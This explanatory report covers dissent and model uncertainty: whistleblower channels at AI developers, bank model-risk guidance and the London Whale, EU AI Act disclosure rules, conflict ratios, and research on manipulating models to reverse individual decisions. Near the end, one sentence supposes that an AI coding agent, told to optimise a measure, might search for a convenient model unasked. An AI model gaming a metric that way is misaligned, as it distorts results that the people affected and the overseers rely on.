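Assigned dissent can still be better than none. In a 1990 review of earlier experiments, Charles Schwenk concluded that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate criticised an expert's recommendation than when they heard the recommendation alone. A red team that breaks into a computer system doesn't need to be sincere, because the break-in itself shows that the system is vulnerable. The experiments matter more for questions of judgement, where the dissenter can offer only an argument. They involved small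 groups that met briefly, so they are weaker evidence about a red team that works on a problem for months.

Readers can also mistake an assigned argument for an ordinary assessment. In 2002 the CIA's deputy director for intelligence asked analysts to "lean far forward" and stretch the evidence for links between Iraq and al-Qaeda as far as they could. The resulting paper included a note that its approach was "purposefully aggressive", but the CIA's regional analysts thought the note did not explain how much they disagreed. Four days after publication, the agency's ombudsman received a complaint that the paper was misleading. A speculative case is useful only if readers know it is speculative and also receive the ordinary assessment.

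### Channels for AI staff

AI developers use red teams widely, but they have been slower to give their own employees a protected way to disagree. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. It dropped these terms after journalists reported them. In October 2024 it published a policy on raising concerns, which included an anonymous hotline. In its safety policy of the same month, Anthropic promised that staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously, and that it would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns publicly.

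California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, forbids developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a *catastrophic risk*, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It also protects those employees if they report that the developer has broken the act. Large developers must have an anonymous internal reporting channel.

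The act differs from the NRC's procedure in most of the details that matter to a dissenter.

| | NRC differing professional opinion | California's AI act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may file | Any employee or contractor | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Subject | Any established technical, legal or policy position related to the agency's mission | A catastrophic danger or a breach of the act |
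| Who reviews it | A panel that the filer helps to arrange | Whoever the company chooses |
| What the filer receives | A written decision with reasons | Monthly updates on the investigation |
| Who else sees it | Senior managers, and the public if the filer asks | Directors and officers, every quarter |
| Next step | Appeal within the agency | Report to the state attorney general or a federal authority |

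The quarterly report to directors prevents a manager from keeping a complaint from the board. The attorney general is also more independent than anyone who hears an appeal at the NRC. But the act leaves out many engineers, who have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects people who report illegal conduct, so it is of little help if the conduct is dangerous but legal. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends existing EU whistleblower rules, which cover contractors, to reports of AI Act breaches.

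Whistleblower laws are designed for wrongdoing and serious danger, but most dissent about a model is a disagreement over evidence. The OpenAI testers who thought in 2025 that GPT-4o's behaviour felt slightly off had no crime or catastrophe to report. An employee who thought Anthropic should have rated a risk "low" instead of "very low" probably wouldn't either. Outside reviews by METR can catch some of these disagreements, but only if the reviewers hear about them. Under a procedure like the NRC's, any of these people could have put an objection in writing, helped to choose who examined it and received reasons for the answer. A developer could offer such a procedure without a new law, and a company that already publishes risk reports could attach the objections its staff agreed to release.

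## Rules on testing and disclosing model uncertainty

A procedure for dissent works only if somebody is willing to object. Regulators can also make rules about the models themselves. For example, they can expect a bank to compare its model with another, or require a software company to tell customers how accurate its product is. Such rules can expose a conflicting prediction that no employee has noticed.

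### Effective challenge

American banks use models to approve loans, value investments and decide how much capital to hold against losses. In April 2011 two of their supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually known by its number, SR 11-7. It covers what to do about models that are wrong or that staff misuse. Its central idea is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. They need the technical skill to understand the model, a reason to criticise it, and enough authority that managers will act on what they find.

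The regulators warned that people who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them, so they wanted banks to seek criticism from outside the business that relies on the model. They also suggested giving decision-makers a range of outputs instead of a single figure, to avoid "spurious precision".

Under SR 11-7, the people who validate a model should generally not be those who built it or use it. They can compare its results with those of another model, which banks often call a *challenger model*. If a bank's main model predicted that 2% of its loans would default and a challenger predicted 5%, the validators would look for the cause of the gap. When a bank adjusts a model, the guidance recommends testing the old and new versions against real outcomes before the new one takes over.

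### The London Whale

Less than a year later, JPMorgan Chase replaced a risk model in the kind of situation that SR 11-7 seems meant for. The bank's chief investment office, which invested its spare deposits, held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. Other traders called Bruno Iksil, a trader in the office's London branch, the "London Whale" because his positions were so big. The portfolio lost more than $6 billion in 2012. A Senate subcommittee investigated for nine months and reviewed nearly 90,000 documents, according to Compliance Week.

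One of the office's main measures of risk was *value at risk*, or VaR. If a portfolio has a daily VaR of $100 million at 95% confidence, it should lose more than $100 million on only about one trading day in 20. In January 2012 the office was over its VaR limit. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes how the bank hurriedly adopted a new model that month, which cut the portfolio's VaR by about half and brought it back under the limit. In April the bank reported that the office's VaR had averaged $67 million in the first quarter. On 10 May it returned to the old model and revised that average to $129 million.

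Staff had been running the new model on spreadsheets, copying in data by hand. JPMorgan's task force reported in 2013 that one formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, as the designer had intended. If a rate rises from 100 to 120, the correct calculation gives 20 ÷ 110, or about 18%, and the mistaken one gives 20 ÷ 220, or about 9%. The mistake made prices look half as volatile as they were, though the task force could not establish how much of the fall in VaR it caused.

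The office's analysts had argued, perhaps sincerely, that the old model exaggerated the risk. But most of the criticism in the office was that risk was overstated. A passage from the subcommittee, reproduced in Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013), describes traders, risk staff and analysts who "frequently attacked the accuracy of the risk metrics" and proposed changes that would lower the results. When the portfolio breached its limits, managers largely ignored the breaches or raised the limits.

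Another of the bank's models, the "comprehensive risk measure", estimated how much the portfolio could lose over a year in very bad conditions. By late February the estimate had reached $6.3 billion, and a risk manager in the office dismissed the numbers as "garbage", according to the subcommittee. The estimate was close to the eventual loss, but that doesn't show the model was accurate, because it estimated an extreme case, not the most likely one. The estimate was still a good reason to distrust a VaR figure that had just halved.

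JPMorgan's independent model review group approved the new model, but its review provided little effective challenge. A report that showed the old and new VaR figures side by side would have been harder to misread. David Hendler, an analyst quoted in Treasury & Risk's *Iksil Took Big Risks for Years* (2012), speculated that the new model's lower figure may have encouraged traders to take bigger positions. The subcommittee later came to a similar conclusion.

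### The guidance now in force

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, as announced in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* retains effective challenge by people with expertise, independence and standing in the organisation. It mentions "benchmarking to other models" as one way to check a model, but does not use the term "challenger model" or require a bank to have one. It omits the 2011 guidance's warning that users seldom challenge results that favour them and its recommendation of a range of outputs over a single figure, both of which bear directly on the London Whale.

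Neither the 2011 guidance nor the 2026 guidance is law, but in 2011 the regulators told banks what they "should" do. In 2026 they mostly describe what "sound practice" involves, and promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. A large bank may well keep using challenger models because its own money is at stake, although that incentive was not enough at JPMorgan.

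SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies regard both as too new and fast-changing. They plan to ask for information about how banks use both kinds, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy note.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act covers many more kinds of decision. It puts duties on *providers*, who develop AI systems, and *deployers*, who use them. The strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which include many used in hiring, education, lending, policing and immigration. These were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used for listed purposes such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

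Three articles of the EU AI Act deal with uncertainty in high-risk systems. Under Article 13, a provider must give deployers instructions that state the system's accuracy, its limitations and the circumstances that could make it less reliable. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or ignore the result. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions.

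Article 14 also has a rule for identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. By contrast, ICE officials reportedly treated a Mobile Fortify match as definitive. But EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate for police, border and immigration authorities, which are the most likely to use such an app.

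None of the three articles requires a provider to build a second model or report where two models disagree. A provider could declare that its system is 80% accurate without indicating that an equally accurate model would have given a particular applicant the opposite result.

### Reporting conflict to deployers

Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that measuring such conflicts could help providers comply with the Act. Providers must tell the authorities how accurate a system is for "specific persons", and must tell deployers about its performance regarding specific persons "when appropriate". Frohnapfel and colleagues reason that if equally accurate models disagree about someone, none of them can make a reliable prediction about that person, so a provider who reports only overall accuracy omits required information.

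That reading is possible, but it requires more than the text does. Frohnapfel and colleagues shorten both provisions when quoting them. The full wording is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a provider could probably comply by reporting accuracy separately for women and men or for different age groups. The Act doesn't mention conflict between models. The researchers present their measure as one possible way to comply. They also recommend that deployers check every person and send contested cases to a human, and acknowledge that this goes beyond the law.

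The detailed technical standards will largely determine what the law requires in practice, because the law presumes that a provider who follows them complies. Standards bodies planned to publish them in 2025 but missed that date, and it is unclear how much the standards will cover individuals.

The proposed tool would show a deployer the conflict ratio for each new case, which is the share of near-best models that give the less common answer. If 140 of 200 models label an applicant high risk and 60 label her low risk, her ratio is 0.3. The highest possible ratio is 0.5. For a whole dataset, the provider would report *δ-ambiguity*, the share of people whose ratio is above a chosen level, δ. With δ set at 0.4, this measure counts only people whose cases split the models almost evenly, while ordinary ambiguity also counts people whose cases have just one dissenting model in 200.

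A provider can obtain a useful set of models fairly easily by retraining its own model with different settings and different samples of the data. Varying the data matters a great deal. Frohnapfel and colleagues created artificial data in which half the points had labels that no model could predict better than chance. When they trained 10,000 models on one fixed sample, the models agreed on many of these points, which made the predictions look far more certain than they should have. Training just 200 models, each on a different random draw from the sample, revealed most of the disagreement.

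One study used COMPAS rearrest data to compare about 500 retrained models with a complete list of more than two million near-best ones. The 500 models gave conflicting predictions for 48% of people, and those on the complete list did so for 52%. The models were small decision trees, which train quickly. Retraining a large neural network hundreds of times would take much more computation.

A provider that reports a conflict ratio should also state the tolerance, which is how far a model's accuracy can fall below the best model's and still count as near-best. In the main experiments, the tolerance was ten percentage points, so with a best model at about 78%, one at 68% could qualify. Marx and colleagues allowed one point. A wide tolerance leads to more conflict, but some of it comes from models that no sensible provider would choose.

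Banerjee and colleagues tested a related method for deciding which predictions a human should check. It combines how strongly a small set of models favours one answer with how much each model's prediction moves when the input changes slightly. Compared with the same check on a single model, it let far fewer wrong predictions through but sent moderately more cases to people. The staff needed for those extra cases may cost a deployer more than the computing.

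### Forecast archives

A conflict ratio summarises disagreement without preserving the individual predictions, but epidemic forecasters have published all of theirs. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, run by researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), collected weekly forecasts from dozens of teams. Each team submitted its forecasts in the same format, with a central estimate and values at set percentiles. The hub kept them in a public archive with the combined forecast, which for most of the pandemic was the median of the teams' values at each percentile.

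A median can hide an outlier completely. If nine models predict 100 deaths and one predicts 300, the median is 100, just as it would be if the tenth had predicted 101. The archive still holds the 300 and the date the team submitted it, so nobody can quietly revise a forecast after the event, and a reviewer can recalculate the combined forecast under another rule.

In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (2022), Cramer, Ray and colleagues used the archive to compare the combined forecast of deaths with 27 individual models. The combined forecast was the most consistently accurate, and about a third of the individual models did no better than a simple baseline. This supports the hub's decision to promote the combined forecast over any one team's.

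Case forecasts did worse. In *Challenges of COVID-19 case forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (2024), Lopez, Cramer and colleagues found that when major waves were growing, fewer than half of the actual case counts fell inside ranges that should have contained 95% of them. The forecasts were therefore least reliable when hospitals most needed them. Because the ranges had been archived, reviewers could see how overconfident the teams had been, not only that their central estimates were wrong.

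The CDC has since set up its own COVID-19 hub, and researchers have built similar archives for influenza and for European countries. These archives contain only the forecasts that teams chose to submit, so they have no record of an odd-looking forecast that a team dropped before the deadline. Epidemic forecasters learn the true figures within weeks, but a court that detains a defendant never finds out whether he would have come to his hearing. An archive of risk scores could therefore show that models disagreed about him, but not which one was right.

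### Choosing a model to reverse one result

All these rules assume that the institution wants an accurate model and chose its model in good faith. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens if the institution wants a particular answer. For instance, a lender in a dispute with a customer could look for an accurate model that would also have refused her loan. The paper distinguishes *soft manipulation*, training many reasonable models and keeping the one that gives the desired result, from *hard manipulation*, editing the numbers inside a trained model.

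A lender can edit a model so that one person's score changes and nobody else's does. Suppose the model has two decision trees, each with a left and a right leaf, and adds up the values of the leaves where a person lands. Ann lands on the left in both trees, Ben lands left then right, and Cara lands right then left. The lender adds 0.5 to both left leaves and subtracts 0.5 from both right ones. Ann's total rises by 1, while the changes cancel out for Ben and Cara. A fourth applicant who landed on the right both times would lose 1, so the lender would need a bigger model to hide the edit. In general, the lender can change any one person's score alone if the model is flexible enough to treat each distinct person separately. The model that Chou and colleagues used for the COMPAS data had 616,100 leaves for 2,164 distinct groups of people.

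They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Changing one prediction among thousands hardly affects that average. Across four standard datasets on credit, income and rearrest, they could separately reverse the decision for each person in the data used for scoring, with one exception, while keeping the Brier score within 1% of the original model's. Reversing the decision for a new applicant, who isn't in that data, need not change the reported accuracy.

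Soft manipulation can change fewer people's results but is harder to detect. Chou and colleagues trained about 2,400 to 2,800 models per dataset. The table shows the share of people whose result at least one acceptable model reversed, under two definitions of "acceptable". The first required only that a model come within 1% of the reference Brier score. The second also required it to pass checks on ranking, calibration and, where the data allowed it, fairness between groups.

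| Dataset | Prediction | Brier score only | With further checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | Repayment of a home-equity loan | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| COMPAS | Rearrest within two years | 38.4% | 22.9% |
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| German credit | Good or bad credit risk | 48.5% | 35.0% |

The German figures come from only 200 people, so they are the least certain. The further checks help, but on the COMPAS data a motivated party could still reverse the result for more than one defendant in five.

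An auditor's chance of noticing depends on what the developer has to hand over.

| What the auditor receives | Edited model | Hand-picked model |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and outputs | Missed | Missed |
| The above, and the chance to test the model with chosen inputs | Missed | Missed |
| All of that, and the code and training data | Caught | Missed |
| All of that, and a plan registered in advance | Caught | Caught |

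In a *black-box audit*, the auditor tests a model without seeing inside it. This fails to detect manipulation because a manipulated model answers every query consistently. An auditor with access to the code can detect an edited model, because retraining gives a different result. But retraining doesn't expose a model that the developer hand-picked from several, because that model does come from the disclosed code and data. To detect the selection, the auditor would have to know about the models the developer discarded.

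The same problem affects estimates that combine many predictions. Chou and colleagues built a model that attributed 32% of the risk of extreme wildfire growth in California to climate change. Among models with nearly the same accuracy, the figure ranged from −11% to 48%. A negative figure would mean that warming had made such fires less likely, which is physically implausible. The further checks narrowed the range to between 1% and 32%, which would still give an oil company defending a lawsuit a strong reason to favor a model at the lower end.

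Chou and colleagues also tested Reconcile, which, like the procedure Haghighat and colleagues proposed, uses past outcomes to settle conflicts between two models. On the COMPAS data, the result favored a deliberately chosen opposing model over the reference model for 31% of people, compared with 7.5% for a model picked at random. Part of the gap arises because a random model often already agrees with the reference model. The gap still suggests that an interested party should not choose which two models to reconcile.

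The paper shows that manipulation is possible but doesn't show that anyone has done it. The London Whale is a poor example, because JPMorgan's new model contained errors and so wasn't an equally good alternative. Manipulation can also happen without a dishonest employee. A company might tell an AI coding agent to get the best value of some measure, and the agent could search for a convenient model without anyone asking it to.

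### Committing in advance

Chou and colleagues recommend *pre-registration* for one-time analyses, such as a DNA comparison for a trial. The analyst files a plan that fixes which models and settings to try and how to choose between them, then carries it out. Drug companies already register their statistical plans for clinical trials. In the Hillary case, STRmix included the defendant at one threshold and excluded him at another. A laboratory that had registered its threshold before examining the sample could have answered any suspicion that it had picked the result. The plan must be filed before any analysis, because an analyst who has already tried several settings in private can register the one that worked.

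A plan is harder to set in advance when a company updates its model every month. Chou and colleagues want companies to keep dated versions of such models. If a lender refuses a loan in March and the customer complains in June, the dispute should be judged using the March model, so the lender can't replace it with one built to win. A company could also commit to a published, general-purpose model with few settings to adjust, which leaves less room to search for a convenient answer. If it must keep its data secret, it could supply cryptographic proof that the model came from a genuine training run. The proof would reveal edited numbers, but it wouldn't show whether the company had hand-picked the model.

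Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, guidelines and standards and 11 court rulings, and found none that required pre-registration. They may have missed some documents because they used a language model to help with the search, though they read the documents it found themselves. They classed SR 26-2 as leaving review to the bank itself, and the AI Act's high-risk rules as guaranteeing documentation but giving access to the model and its training data only in some cases.

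Conflict ratios might provide a partial check against manipulation, though the paper doesn't test this. If a lender edits its model to refuse Ann, and 200 independently trained models would all accept her, the refusal stands out. The check is weaker against soft manipulation, which works best on people about whom unmanipulated models already disagree. It fails if the lender also chooses the 200 models, so a regulator or the customer's own expert would have to train them.

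### A specimen record

An institution can record which predictions it rejected before any law requires it to. For example, an imaginary pretrial office could keep the following record for Baker, the defendant whom two models rated about 90% likely to miss a court date and a third rated 15% likely.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Baker must telephone the office every week until the hearing |
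| Adopted output | High risk: 89%, the average of Models A and B (threshold 50%) |
| Confidence | Of 120 earlier defendants with scores of 85–94%, 102 missed their date (85%) |
| Dissenting output | Model C: 15% (average of all three models: 64%) |
| Reason for setting it aside | Model C had no records from the neighbouring county, where Baker missed two court dates last year. The court there confirmed both. |
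| Model versions | A 4.2, B 1.9 and C 2.0, stored with the data each received |
| Person responsible | R. Osei, pretrial officer |
| Review | Baker's lawyer has a copy and can ask for a new run with corrected data |

Baker's lawyer can check Osei's reason by asking the neighbouring county about the two missed dates. If Osei had written only "outlier", the lawyer would have nothing to check. All three models gave Adams just over 50%, so the dissent line for Adams would read "none" and the confidence line would matter most.

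An office with hundreds of cases a week could let software fill in everything except the reason, and ask for a reason only when a model's score falls on the other side of the threshold. After a year, the office could look up the defendants who were released after Osei and her colleagues set aside a dissenting score, and count how many came to court.
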